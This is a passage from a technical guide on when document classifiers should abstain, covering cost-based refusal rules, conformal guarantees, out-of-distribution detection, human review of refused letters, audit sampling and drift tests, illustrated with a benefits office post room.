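Research on abstention has mostly left such costs aside. Rabanser and Papernot count every error equally and list label-dependent costs as future work. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil and colleagues rank wrongly supporting a scientific claim as more costly than wrongly refuting one, so their system refutes a claim if any critical condition fails but supports it only if all of them hold. But they give abstaining a cost of zero, which, taken literally, would make it best to abstain on everything. They also choose their thresholds by judgement instead of deriving them from costs.

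### When the confidence is wrong

Chow's rule works only if p is the real chance that the label is correct. Larson and Leach found that RoBERTa had a mean top share of 0.99 but an accuracy of 90% on the shifted pages described in the first section. An office that used 0.99 as p would expect labelling to cost 50p a page. The real average would be £5, which is more than it would cost to send every one of those pages to a clerk.

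The court summons had a top share of 95%, just below the 96% threshold, so the system does not label it. If its logit for appeal had been 5.5 instead of 5, its top share would have been 97% and the system would have labelled it. The estimated cost of labelling under the rule would have been about £1.50, but the actual cost would have been £50 because no label is correct.

Better calibration on in-scope letters would not solve this. Suppose 100 letters arrive with the same mention of a hearing and a deadline, of which 30 are appeals, one is medical evidence and 69 are out-of-scope summonses. A classifier trained only on the 31 in-scope letters would give "appeal" a probability of 30/31, or 97%. That is correct for in-scope letters, but only 30% of the letters that arrive are appeals.

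*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this. For any fixed threshold on the top share, there is a mix of documents on which the threshold gives different decisions from the best possible rule. The highest logit can fail in the same way, because it also contains no information about what the out-of-scope documents look like.

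### One rule for both kinds of error

Narasimhan and colleagues then derive the best rule for a system that receives both ambiguous in-scope documents and out-of-scope ones. It should refuse a document x when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,\big(1-\max_i p_i(x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

The first term is the chance of an ordinary mistake, multiplied by its cost. In the second, P_out(x) and P_in(x) measure how common documents like x are among out-of-scope and in-scope documents, so their ratio is large when x is typical of out-of-scope post. c_in is the cost of refusing an in-scope document, and c_out is the cost of accepting an out-of-scope one, adjusted for how often such documents arrive. If c_out is zero, only the first term remains, and the formula becomes Chow's rule.

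With the post room's costs, the rule is to refuse a letter when

$$50\,(1-p) + 48\,o > 2$$

Here p is the top share, assumed correct for in-scope letters, and o is the odds that the letter is out of scope. The second cost is £48 instead of £50 because an out-of-scope letter would have needed the £2 review anyway.

Suppose three letters each have a top share of 97%, which adds £1.50 to each total. The first closely resembles ordinary appeals, and only one such letter in 1,000 is out of scope, so its total is £1.55 and the system labels it. The second has the post room's average odds of being out of scope, 200 to 9,800. These add 98p, bringing the total to £2.48, so the system refuses it. The third is the summons-like letter above, with odds of 69 to 31. Its total is over £100, so the system refuses it too. Once the chance that a letter is out of scope passes 4%, the system should refuse it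 however high its top share.

The odds are hard to estimate. Narasimhan and colleagues give two methods. The first puts an existing familiarity score into the formula in place of the ratio. An office that used kNN distance would first have to convert it, because a distance of 3 is not a ratio of probabilities. The second trains a model to distinguish known in-scope documents from an unlabelled mixture collected while the system is running, such as the 10,000 letters a post room receives every day.

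They tested both methods on photographs and measured a weighted error rate, averaged over every possible share of refusals. A missed out-of-scope image counted three times as much as an ordinary mistake, and lower scores are better. In one test with house numbers as the out-of-scope images, the top share scored 0.318 and the combined rule scored 0.204. With surface textures, the same version of the combined rule did worse than the top share, at 0.461 against 0.350.

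On a larger set of photographs, the combined rule beat the top share on five of eight out-of-scope collections with one familiarity score, but did worse on all eight with another. The formula cannot compensate for a poor estimate of scope, so an office should test the score before combining it. The trained method often did best when the out-of-scope images in the mixture came from the same source as those in the test, but methods trained only on in-scope images were often better when the sources differed. A model trained on last winter's summonses could have the same problem with this winter's heating-grant forms.

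Half of the images in these tests were out of scope, compared with 2% of the letters in the post room.

### One day in the post room

Larson and Leach's best trained model accepted 59.5% of out-of-scope pages at the threshold that kept 95% of in-scope ones, as the previous section reported. At those rates, a system that received 9,800 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope letters would refuse 490 in-scope letters and 81 out-of-scope ones. It would wrongly label the other 119 out-of-scope letters. About 14% of the 571 refused letters would be out of scope.

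The table compares this with stricter thresholds. No published rates exist for those, so the 35% and 20% are assumptions. In the cost column, each refused letter costs £2 and each out-of-scope letter that the classifier labels costs £50.

| In-scope accepted | Out-of-scope accepted | In-scope refused | Out-of-scope refused | Out-of-scope labelled | Out-of-scope share of refused pile | Cost per day |
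|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no refusals) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 200 | – | £10,000 |
| 95% | 59.5% | 490 | 81 | 119 | 14% | £7,092 |
| 85% | 35% (assumed) | 1,470 | 130 | 70 | 8% | £6,700 |
| 70% | 20% (assumed) | 2,940 | 160 | 40 | 5% | £8,200 |

Moving the threshold from 95% to 85% adds 1,029 reviews and catches 49 more out-of-scope letters, or about 21 reviews for each extra letter caught. This is worthwhile because an error counts as much as 25 reviews. Moving on to 70% is not, because it takes 50 reviews for each extra letter. A manager who judged the system by the share of refusals that were justified would wrongly choose 95% over 85%, because out-of-scope letters make up a smaller share of the refused pile at 85%.

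The costs leave out ordinary mistakes on in-scope letters, which makes lenient thresholds look better than they are. If the classifier would have mislabelled one in five of the 490 in-scope letters refused at 95%, refusing them saves another £4,900. An office can replace the one-in-five guess by recording which label the classifier would have given each refused letter.

The 59.5% figure illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict results in a real post room. It comes from benchmark pages, some far easier to refuse than a summons, and it was the lowest of 13 results, so it may be partly due to luck. Before using the table, an office should replace the rates with its own test results.

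Some offices have a fixed number of clerks, and the next section covers how much they can review. Narasimhan and colleagues' method also works with a cap on the share of documents refused, instead of a penalty for each refusal.

### A limit on wrongful refusals

None of these thresholds comes with a guarantee. Conformal p-values provide one, for a single kind of error. The office sets aside a calibration set, which is a random sample of in-scope letters that played no part in training, and computes a familiarity score for each. When a new letter arrives, the system counts how many calibration letters look no more familiar than it does. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, gives the standard formula, which for familiarity scores becomes

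$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \le s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

Here n is the number of calibration letters, s_i is the score of letter i, and # means "the number of". (This p is unrelated to the probability p in Chow's rule.) With 999 calibration letters, of which 12 are less familiar than the new one and none ties with it, the result is

$$p = \frac{1+12}{999+1} = 0.013$$

If the office refuses letters with a p-value of 0.05 or less, the system refuses this one.

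If the new letter comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to have any familiarity rank among the 1,000 letters. The system refuses it only if it is among the 50 least familiar, so the chance of refusal is 5%. This guarantee requires only that the letters be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities, so it holds for any classifier and any familiarity score.

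The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the office might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that p-values for different new documents depend on one another because they all use the same calibration set. An unlucky set therefore affects every later decision. With 999 letters, the true rate of wrongful refusals would usually lie between about 3.7% and 6.4%, or roughly 360 to 630 in-scope letters a day in the post room. Bates and colleagues also construct p-values that stay valid for an office's particular calibration set, and a bound on any detector's false-alarm rate at every threshold.

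Using training letters for calibration breaks the guarantee. The model has learned from them, so they tend to look more familiar than new letters of the same kind, and the system refuses too many new ones.

Conformal p-values do not guarantee how many out-of-scope letters the system catches. If the summons looks more familiar than 700 of the 999 calibration letters, its p-value is 0.701 and the system labels it. A system that scored letters at random would meet the same guarantee by refusing 5% of in-scope letters, but it would also refuse only 5% of out-of-scope ones. A supplier's "statistically guaranteed 5% error rate" may cover only in-scope letters that are wrongly refused, so a buyer should ask which error is guaranteed.

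The limit also applies to in-scope letters as a whole. Suppose 1% of them are in Polish and the system refuses 60% of those. Those refusals add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, so the system can stay within 5% while most Polish-speaking claimants wait for a clerk. A separate calibration set for Polish letters would limit refusals of those letters too, but the system would then accept more letters that the classifier may not be able to read. The limit does not cover letters on a redesigned form until the office adds some to the calibration set.

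### Why no guarantee covers every unfamiliar document

A guarantee that the system catches most out-of-scope documents, whatever they are, would be more useful, but nobody can give one without further assumptions. Suppose letters headed "Hardship review" start to arrive, and no training letter had that heading. They might be a new version of the appeal form, which the system should accept, or letters from a debt-collection firm, which it should refuse. The training data is the same in both cases, so a detector that makes the right decision in one case makes the wrong one in the other. Collecting more old letters would not help, however many there were.

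*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) treats the problem formally. Detection is learnable if, given enough in-scope training documents, the error rate gets as close as desired to the best that any model in a chosen family could achieve, whichever out-of-scope documents arrive. One condition for this is

$$\inf_h R(h) = (1-\pi)\,\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \pi\,\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

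Here h is a model in the family, π is the share of out-of-scope documents, R_in and R_out are the model's error rates on the two groups, R is its overall error rate, and inf is the lowest value that any model in the family can reach or approach. The equation means that a single model can come as close as desired to the best result on both groups at once. If the family forced a trade-off between them, the training program would have to set the balance without any out-of-scope documents to base it on.

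For one class of problems, the paper proves that detection is learnable only if the family contains every possible function from documents to labels, except perhaps the one that refuses everything. Real classifiers use much more restricted families, partly because they need a restriction to generalise from a few thousand letters.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that the existing theory is too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. The usual definition of learnability requires a single number of training documents that is enough for every possible problem. They also consider a weaker definition, which lets the number depend on the problem, and several of the negative results become positive under it. This improves the theory but is of limited help to a post room, which does not know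 in advance which problem it has and so cannot tell whether it has collected enough letters.

### Using unlabelled letters from the new intake

The "Hardship review" problem becomes easier if developers have some of the October letters, even without labels. Goldwasser and colleagues built a theory on this idea in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). In their setting, PQ learning, P is the source of the old documents and Q is the source of the new ones. The learner receives labelled documents from P and unlabelled documents from Q. It returns a classifier and a set of documents on which that classifier may give a label. Q can differ from P in any way, and an adversary who knows the learning algorithm may even choose Q.

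Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for new documents whose labels the old data does not settle:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled documents.
2. Search for a competing classifier that agrees with the first on the old documents but disagrees with it on as many of the new ones as possible. Disagreeing on one old document counts for more than disagreeing on all the new ones.
3. If the two disagree on more than a chosen share ε of the new documents, refuse wherever they disagree.
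4. Repeat with the documents that remain, and stop when no competitor disagrees on more than ε.

*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains that there are fewer than 1/ε rounds because each round refuses more than a fraction ε of the new documents. If ε is 5%, there are at most 19 rounds.

Suppose every appeal in the old data mentions both a hearing and a decision by the benefits office. One classifier could rely on "hearing" and another on "decision", and both would label the old letters correctly. A summons mentions a hearing but no decision by the office, so the two classifiers disagree and the system refuses it. Rejectron searches for a second classifier that disagrees with the first, unlike an ordinary ensemble, whose models may all rely on "hearing".

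As *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) summarizes the guarantee, the share of old-type documents that the system refuses and its error on the new documents it accepts are both at most proportional to the chosen tolerance. Halving the tolerance requires roughly four times as many documents.

The guarantee does not limit how many new documents the system refuses. If the new intake has nothing in common with the old, refusing all of it satisfies the guarantee. How many it refuses also depends on how flexible the family of classifiers is. If the family is very flexible, another classifier in it will agree with the chosen one on all the old letters but disagree on almost any new one, so coverage may fall sharply. A very rigid family may not include the correct way of labelling the new letters, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

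This last condition matters a great deal for out-of-scope letters. The theory assumes that every document has a correct label and that some classifier in the family assigns it. None of the five labels fits a summons, so the family would have to include classifiers that can answer "other". The theory also assumes that training finds the best classifier in the family, which nobody can promise for a large neural network. The guarantee covers only the intake that supplied the unlabelled letters, so the developers have to run the algorithm again if a different mix of letters starts to arrive in January.

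Goel and colleagues extend the idea to systems that make a series of decisions, such as controlling a robot or planning a patient's treatment. The system learns from recorded examples of an expert and stops as soon as one of a small group of competing models, called validators, would have acted differently. They require the system to stop rarely in the old setting and to do little worse than the expert before it stops in the new one. The first requirement is needed because a system that always stops would meet the second but be useless. Their proof that a small group is enough uses the same symmetry as conformal p-values. If a rival model and K validators are all drawn at random from the same pool, the chance that the rival disagrees before any validator does is at most 1 in K + 1.

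### How abstention gets worse under shift

Most offices will set a threshold on a confidence score without using any of this theory. Rabanser and Papernot measured how such a threshold performs when the inputs change. They used the selective classification gap from the first section, which compares a classifier with a perfect ranking of its own answers.

Rabanser and Papernot shifted the inputs by shearing, rotating and moving points in a simple artificial dataset, corrupting photographs at several levels of severity, and testing a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. The stronger the shift, the further the classifiers fell below their ideal. That ideal already allows for the drop in overall accuracy, so the wider gap means that the confidence scores also became worse at ranking correct predictions above mistakes. None of these experiments used documents, and Rabanser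 and Papernot leave the refusal of out-of-scope inputs to later work.

An office that sets its threshold in spring can therefore expect two losses after its forms are redesigned. It should not assume that the system will refuse more letters to offset the extra mistakes.

### SHIFT-JEV

In *SHIFT-JEV*, an October 2026 preprint, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues tried to keep the error rate among answered inputs below a target despite such shifts. They used small open language models that choose from a list of options, as a system for sorting letters would. Their risk score combines several signs of uncertainty, including the top share, its lead over the second label's share, and the number of options.

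Saeed and colleagues choose the threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. It starts with the strictest threshold and uses labelled calibration examples to compute an upper bound on the error rate, at 90% confidence. If the bound is below the target, the procedure moves to the next, more lenient threshold. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. If calibration and later inputs are exchangeable, the error rate among answered inputs stays within the target with at least 90% probability. This guarantee is closer to what a post room's staff need than a limit on wrongful refusals. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data does not contain, so for those they count how often the system missed its target.

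The nine shifted test sets included banking requests with 77 possible labels, financial tweets, a set of requests where half fitted no topic on the list, and familiar questions with reordered or reworded options. With three training runs, that makes 27 tests per model. The target error rate was 10%.

| Refusal rule | Tests over target, 0.6-billion-parameter model | Coverage | Tests over target, 4-billion-parameter model | Coverage |
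|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top share, Learn-then-Test threshold | 15 | 43.4% | 5 | 55.5% |
| Uncertainty score, Learn-then-Test threshold | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
| Conformal prediction sets | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |

The last rule answers only when a conformal method leaves a single plausible label. It did badly because its guarantee covers how often the set of plausible labels contains the right one, not the error rate among answers. On the smaller model, the uncertainty score did much better than the top share when both thresholds were set the same way. The rest of SHIFT-JEV added little. The 27 tests share many questions, so small differences between the counts mean nothing.

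The full system never exceeded the 5% target, but only because it answered 0% of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger. Saeed and colleagues call this result vacuous. Strict targets are hard to certify because even a classifier that makes no mistakes on the calibration examples it answers must answer at least 45 of them before the upper bound falls below 5%.

Distance from the training data was almost useless for predicting errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 on the smaller model and 0.50 on the larger. Adding it to the risk score caused more tests to exceed the target. This supports Li and colleagues' argument, described in the previous section, that being unusual and being wrong are different things.

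The test most like the summons removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining option was wrong. SHIFT-JEV abstained on 40% of these questions with the smaller model and 41% with the larger. The figure for the larger model is an average of three training runs, which gave 72%, 14% and 38%, so an office could retrain the same system on the same data and get a very different level of protection.

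Saeed and colleagues also monitored inputs for shifts as they arrived. Confidence and distance scores almost never revealed a change in only the mix of topics. Comparing the labels in each window of 50 inputs with their usual frequencies detected 95% to 99% of complete changes, after about 36 inputs. It also raised false alarms in 6% to 10% of unchanged streams. An alarm switched the system to a stricter threshold. On general-knowledge questions, this cut the share of streams over target from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

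After a shift, the office can label some of the new letters and certify a new threshold for them. Saeed and colleagues did this after retraining, with 160 labelled examples from each new source. On the requests that often fitted no topic, coverage rose from zero to between 44% and 67%, with an error rate under 5%. On the financial tweets, with the new thresholds, the smaller model answered 1.2% of inputs and got 40% of those wrong, while the larger one answered 7.3% and got 27% of those wrong.

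## Handling refused documents and auditing accepted ones

With a threshold that accepts 95% of in-scope letters, the post room refuses 571 letters a day and labels 9,429. A refusal protects the sender only if somebody reads the letter soon. About 119 of the labelled letters fit none of the labels, and nobody will find those unless the office checks the letters it has labelled.

### A route for each refusal

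Each refused letter needs a team, a deadline and a recorded reason. Software can fill in the reason because it records which check or score stopped the letter. A letter marked "Language: Polish" can go straight to someone who reads Polish, but if it is marked only "refused", a clerk has to work out what went wrong. The reasons are also worth counting, because if "garbled text" refusals triple in a day, the scanner may be faulty.

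The table gives invented rules that an office could start from.

| Recorded reason | Who opens the letter | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable or incomplete scan | The scanning team, with the paper original | Same day |
| Not in English | Staff who read the language, or a translator | Two working days |
| Low familiarity score | A clerk who knows all five queues | One working day |
| Two labels nearly tied | A clerk from either queue | One working day |
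| Any of these, plus a word such as "evicted" or "hearing" | A senior clerk | Same day |

The deadline should run from the day the letter arrived. If a claimant has a month to appeal and the letter arrives on day 28, the office must be able to show that it arrived on time, even if a clerk doesn't open it until day 32. The scanning team must also keep the paper letter until someone confirms its label.

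### How refusal turns into delay

Suppose reviewers can open 600 refused letters a day, enough for the usual 571, but a redesigned form raises refusals to 750 a day. The backlog then grows by 150 letters a day. After 20 working days it holds 3,000, and a newly refused letter waits five working days for review.

The backlog remains after the form is fixed. Once refusals drop back to 571 a day, the reviewers can clear only 29 letters a day from the backlog, so clearing 3,000 takes 103 working days, or nearly five months. A team that could open 700 letters a day would have had a backlog of only 1,000 and cleared it in eight days. A review team therefore needs spare capacity, even though the team will look underused in most weeks.

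The office should decide in advance what happens when the queue exceeds capacity. One workable rule is to move staff over from the ordinary queues once the oldest unopened letter is two days old, and have a clerk skim the entire backlog for deadlines and signs of danger. Otherwise, if letters are opened in order of arrival, a newly arrived summons for Friday's hearing would wait behind all the older ones. At five seconds a letter, skimming 3,000 takes about four hours.

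A manager may also be tempted to loosen the threshold, which saves reviews but lets more out-of-scope letters into the queues. That may be the right choice in a bad month, when a refusal can mean a week's wait on top of the £2 review. But a named person should make the decision and set a date for reversing it. Otherwise clerks under pressure will loosen the system informally by approving refused letters in bulk.

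### What reviewers should see

A reviewer could see the label the classifier would have given, the fact that it refused, both, or neither. This choice affects how well reviewers do the work.

McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, studied people who check government records for material that should stay closed. Their eight participants had backgrounds in politics or international relations but were not expert reviewers. Each read 60 real government documents, in batches of 20 that contained five sensitive documents each, and looked for personal information and anything that could damage international relations.

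For one batch, participants saw no predictions. For another, they saw predictions from a simulated classifier that flagged three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the other 15. For the remaining batch, the predictions were always right.

| | No predictions | Imperfect predictions | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents that reviewers caught | 33% | 58% | 85% |
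| Other documents that they correctly cleared | 68% | 80% | 77% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Reading speed, words a minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two rows, so 0.50 is no better than chance. Predictions clearly helped, but reviewers using the imperfect classifier did about as well as it would have done alone (0.69 against 0.70) and still missed 42% of the sensitive documents. This is a concern for any office that relies on human review to catch the classifier's mistakes. The reviewers also read about 95 words a minute faster when they agreed with the prediction, which may mean they read less carefully.

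The interface showed a confidence score beside each prediction. Reviewers tended to agree more with high-confidence predictions, but the differences between individual confidence levels were not statistically significant, and the score had no clear effect on speed. With eight participants, the study could have missed a modest effect. Each condition also seems to have used a different set of 20 documents, so easier documents could explain part of the improvement.

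McDonald and colleagues' classifier made a prediction for every document. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested people on cases that a model had refused. They recruited 198 people online to judge whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photographs, 20 under each of four conditions.

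People were right 58.4% of the time when they were told neither the model's prediction nor that it had deferred to them. When they were told only that it had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the message as a sign of a hard case and concentrated more. Across all conditions, showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

The harm came from the model's mistakes. Seeing only the prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong, compared with seeing no message. On those figures, showing the prediction improves overall accuracy only if the model is right on more than 63% of the cases it refuses. Bondi and colleagues chose photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. It was right on about 58% of all the photographs it refused, so the harm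 in real use would probably have been smaller.

The post room could fall on either side of that line. If the classifier would have labelled four in five of the 490 refused in-scope letters correctly, it would be right on 392 of 571, or 69%. But showing the clerk its labels would also mean showing a wrong label on all 81 out-of-scope letters, and catching those letters is a major reason for refusing documents. It seems safer to hide the classifier's label until the clerk has chosen one, then show it and ask for a second look if the two differ. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, and Bondi and colleagues do not expect their own results to hold for every task.

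Telling people about a refusal can also backfire. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases alone and then six with a model's help. One group saw the model's score for every cause. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead.

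| On the predictions the system was designed to withhold | No model | All predictions shown | Model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that they gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although every clinician had ticked a box saying they understood that it was not. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

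As in these cases, software labels some pages of an immigration file and leaves others unlabeled. An officer may take a missing label as a sign that the page doesn't matter. The message "Nobody has sorted this page" is better than an empty field, and the software can require the officer to make a decision on each such page before closing the file.

Another option is to show the reviewer evidence instead of a verdict. *Decision support for detecting sensitive text in government records* (Branting, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes the FOIA Assistant, which highlights passages that may be exempt from release. Analysts then accept or reject each one. This gives them specific text to check, but may make it easier to overlook a sensitive sentence that the software failed to highlight.

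### Who waits longest

As with the Polish letters, a low overall refusal rate can hide long waits for a small group. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 in-scope letters are handwritten, and the system refuses 490 of the in-scope letters, divided as follows.

| | Typed | Handwritten |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope letters a day | 9,000 | 800 |
| Refused | 290 | 200 |
| Coverage | 96.8% | 75% |
| Average added wait if the review queue takes five days | 0.2 days | 1.25 days |

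The gap could be wider in an immigration office. Applicants from a country that sends few people may have certificates that the classifier has hardly ever processed, and it may refuse nearly all of them. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but together they make the same people wait every time they send something.

Refusing more letters does not necessarily protect these groups from errors either. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections, including photographs, chest X-rays and online comments. They divided each collection into groups by the correct label and a misleading cue, such as whether an X-ray showed a medical device. Then they raised the confidence threshold and measured accuracy in each group.

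Average accuracy improved on all five collections, but the results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. In recognising hair colour in photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the system refused more inputs. On three other collections, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the system refused half of all inputs, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

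A stricter confidence threshold can lower accuracy on a group of documents when the classifier is confidently wrong about that group. Suppose it labels 100 handwritten appeals and gets 60 right, but with low confidence. It gets the other 40 wrong, mostly with high confidence because the scanner software has misread them as something familiar. A stricter threshold might refuse 40 of the correct labels and only 10 of the wrong ones. Of the 50 appeals still labeled, 20 are labeled correctly, so accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, and the senders of the 50 refused appeals have to wait for a clerk.

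Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training classifiers to perform about equally well on every group before any refusals. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. The method requires a group label for every training example. An office rarely records its correspondents' age or ethnicity, but it can record whether a letter is handwritten, what language it is in and which country issued a certificate.

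For each of these groups, the office should track coverage, selective risk and the time until a person opens a refused letter. Lowering the threshold for a group with low coverage would reduce delays but produce more wrong labels. More training examples help in the long run. Until then, the office can assign dedicated reviewers to the group's letters and set a shorter deadline.

### Sampling what the system accepted

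In a lawsuit, each side may have to search its files for relevant documents, and software often sets most of the files aside as irrelevant. Lawyers have a standard way to check these unread files, called an elusion test. They review a random sample and use the share that is relevant to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional body for people who handle electronic evidence, explains this estimate.

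The post room can test its accepted letters in the same way. Clerks draw 300 at random and sort them without seeing the classifier's labels. If they find no errors at all, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the error rate. With an error rate of p, the chance of drawing n letters without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

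For 300 letters, the limit is about 1%, with 95% confidence. That still allows for 94 wrong labels a day among the 9,429.

Suppose instead that the clerks find four out-of-scope letters, about as many as the post room should expect. The best estimate of the rate is then 1.3%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.4%, or roughly 35 to 320 letters a day. One sample of 300 is enough to detect a very high rate, but too small to tell an acceptable month from a bad one. Checking 300 letters every day takes one clerk less than two hours a day at 20 seconds a letter, and after 20 days the office has 6,000 letters to base its estimate on.

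A detector can also miss most out-of-scope letters while the error rate in the accepted pile stays low. The 119 out-of-scope letters that get through are only 1.3% of accepted letters, but 60% of all the out-of-scope letters that arrived. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns of this in legal work, where an elusion sample on its own can overestimate the share of relevant documents found. It recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. The post room doesn't need an extra sample of refused letters, because clerks already open all of them and can count the 81 that are out of scope.

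Auditors also make mistakes. If a clerk wrongly rejects 1% of correct labels, a sample of 300 will contain about three apparent errors even when the classifier has made none. A second clerk should check each apparent error before it counts. The problem is much larger for judgements about sensitivity, where McDonald and colleagues cite only moderate agreement among expert reviewers (a kappa of 0.44).

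### Why a rare form escapes the sample

Suppose five copies of the heating-grant form arrive each day. The system refuses two and labels three as new claims. Over 20 working days, it accepts 60 copies among about 188,600 letters. A random sample of 300 letters from that month has a 91% chance of containing none of these copies. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, clerks would need to read about 9,200 letters. Clerks reading the daily samples of 300 would take 11 days on average to find the first copy, by which time more than 30 would be in the wrong queue.

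The office can improve its chances of finding errors by sampling more heavily from letters with low familiarity scores. It could check 150 of the 1,000 accepted letters with the lowest scores and 150 of the other 8,429. If clerks find 12 errors in the low-scoring sample and one in the other, the estimated totals are 80 and 56 letters, so the overall error rate is 136 out of 9,429, or 1.4%. Simply dividing 13 errors by 300 letters would give 4.3%, three times the estimated rate.

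Sampling low-scoring letters more heavily finds more errors for the same work, but the court summons had one of the highest scores in the post room, and only the random half of the audit could catch letters like it. The audit should therefore also include extra letters from the queues where a mistake does the most harm, whatever their scores.

### Testing a whole batch for change

Software can compare all of this week's letters with an earlier week's without anybody reading them. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested several methods for this kind of comparison on two collections of small images. They altered some of the images, for example by rotating them or adding noise, and measured how often each method detected the change.

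The best method overall used the classifier's own shares. For each label, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the old and new distributions of that label's share:

$$Z = \sup_z \,\lvert F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)\rvert$$

F(z) is the proportion of letters whose share for the label is at most z, and Z is the largest gap between the two curves. Suppose 70% of last month's letters had an "appeal" share of at most 0.1 but only 55% of this week's do, and the gap is smaller everywhere else. Then Z is 0.15. The test converts Z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. Testing five labels gives five chances of a false alarm, so the system uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, and raises an alarm only if one of the p-values is below 0.05 / 5 = 0.01.

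The method's success depended on how many images had changed.

| Share of images altered | Detected with 100 images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that methods that examine single items may be better for detecting changes that affect only 10% of a batch. The heating-grant form makes up 0.05% of the post, so a batch test has practically no chance of detecting it. A batch test could more realistically detect a redesign of the main claim form.

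If a supplier returns only labels, the office can still compare how many letters each queue receives. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 letters on a normal day go to "new claim". Chance alone changes that number by about 40 either way, so three heating-grant forms would go unnoticed, but 300 misrouted copies of a redesigned form would be noticeable. The office should compare each day with the same weekday, since real post varies more than chance would suggest. Label counts detected fewer changes than shares did in Rabanser and colleagues' tests, but they were far better at detecting a new mix of topics in the October SHIFT-JEV tests, so it makes sense to run both.

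Later work gives some reasons for caution about using these tests on text. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reports reproducing several of the original detection rates, but those rates are for images. *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023) applied similar tests to text, and one of them, maximum mean discrepancy, signalled a change even when there was none. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did better, but in the same experiment its average p-value on unchanged text was 0.05, when a sound test should average about 0.5.

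*ASK-NN* (2026) solved a similar problem in telling human abstracts from machine-written ones by shuffling the texts. The software mixes the old and new texts, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and records how large a difference arises by chance. An office can also run any test on pairs of past weeks in which nothing unusual happened. Staff will soon ignore a test that raises an alarm on one in three of these pairs.

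*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that larger batches make detection easier but delay it. The post room collects 1,000 letters before mid-morning. An office that receives 50 a day needs 20 working days to collect that many, and would do better to read a sample each week.

### Telling harmful change from harmless change

An alarm means the letters are different, but the difference may not matter. Tests by Rabanser and colleagues detected a difference between the official training and test sets of a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The sixes leaned slightly to the right in one set, but the classifier still classified them well.

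To find out what had changed, they trained a second classifier to tell old items from new ones and looked at those it most confidently called new. A clerk in the post room might open the top 50 letters and find that 45 are the redesigned claim form. If the original classifier has labelled those letters correctly, the office can carry on. Checking 50 letters takes far less work than labelling the whole batch, but it gives no estimate of the overall error rate, because those 50 were chosen for being the least like the old ones.

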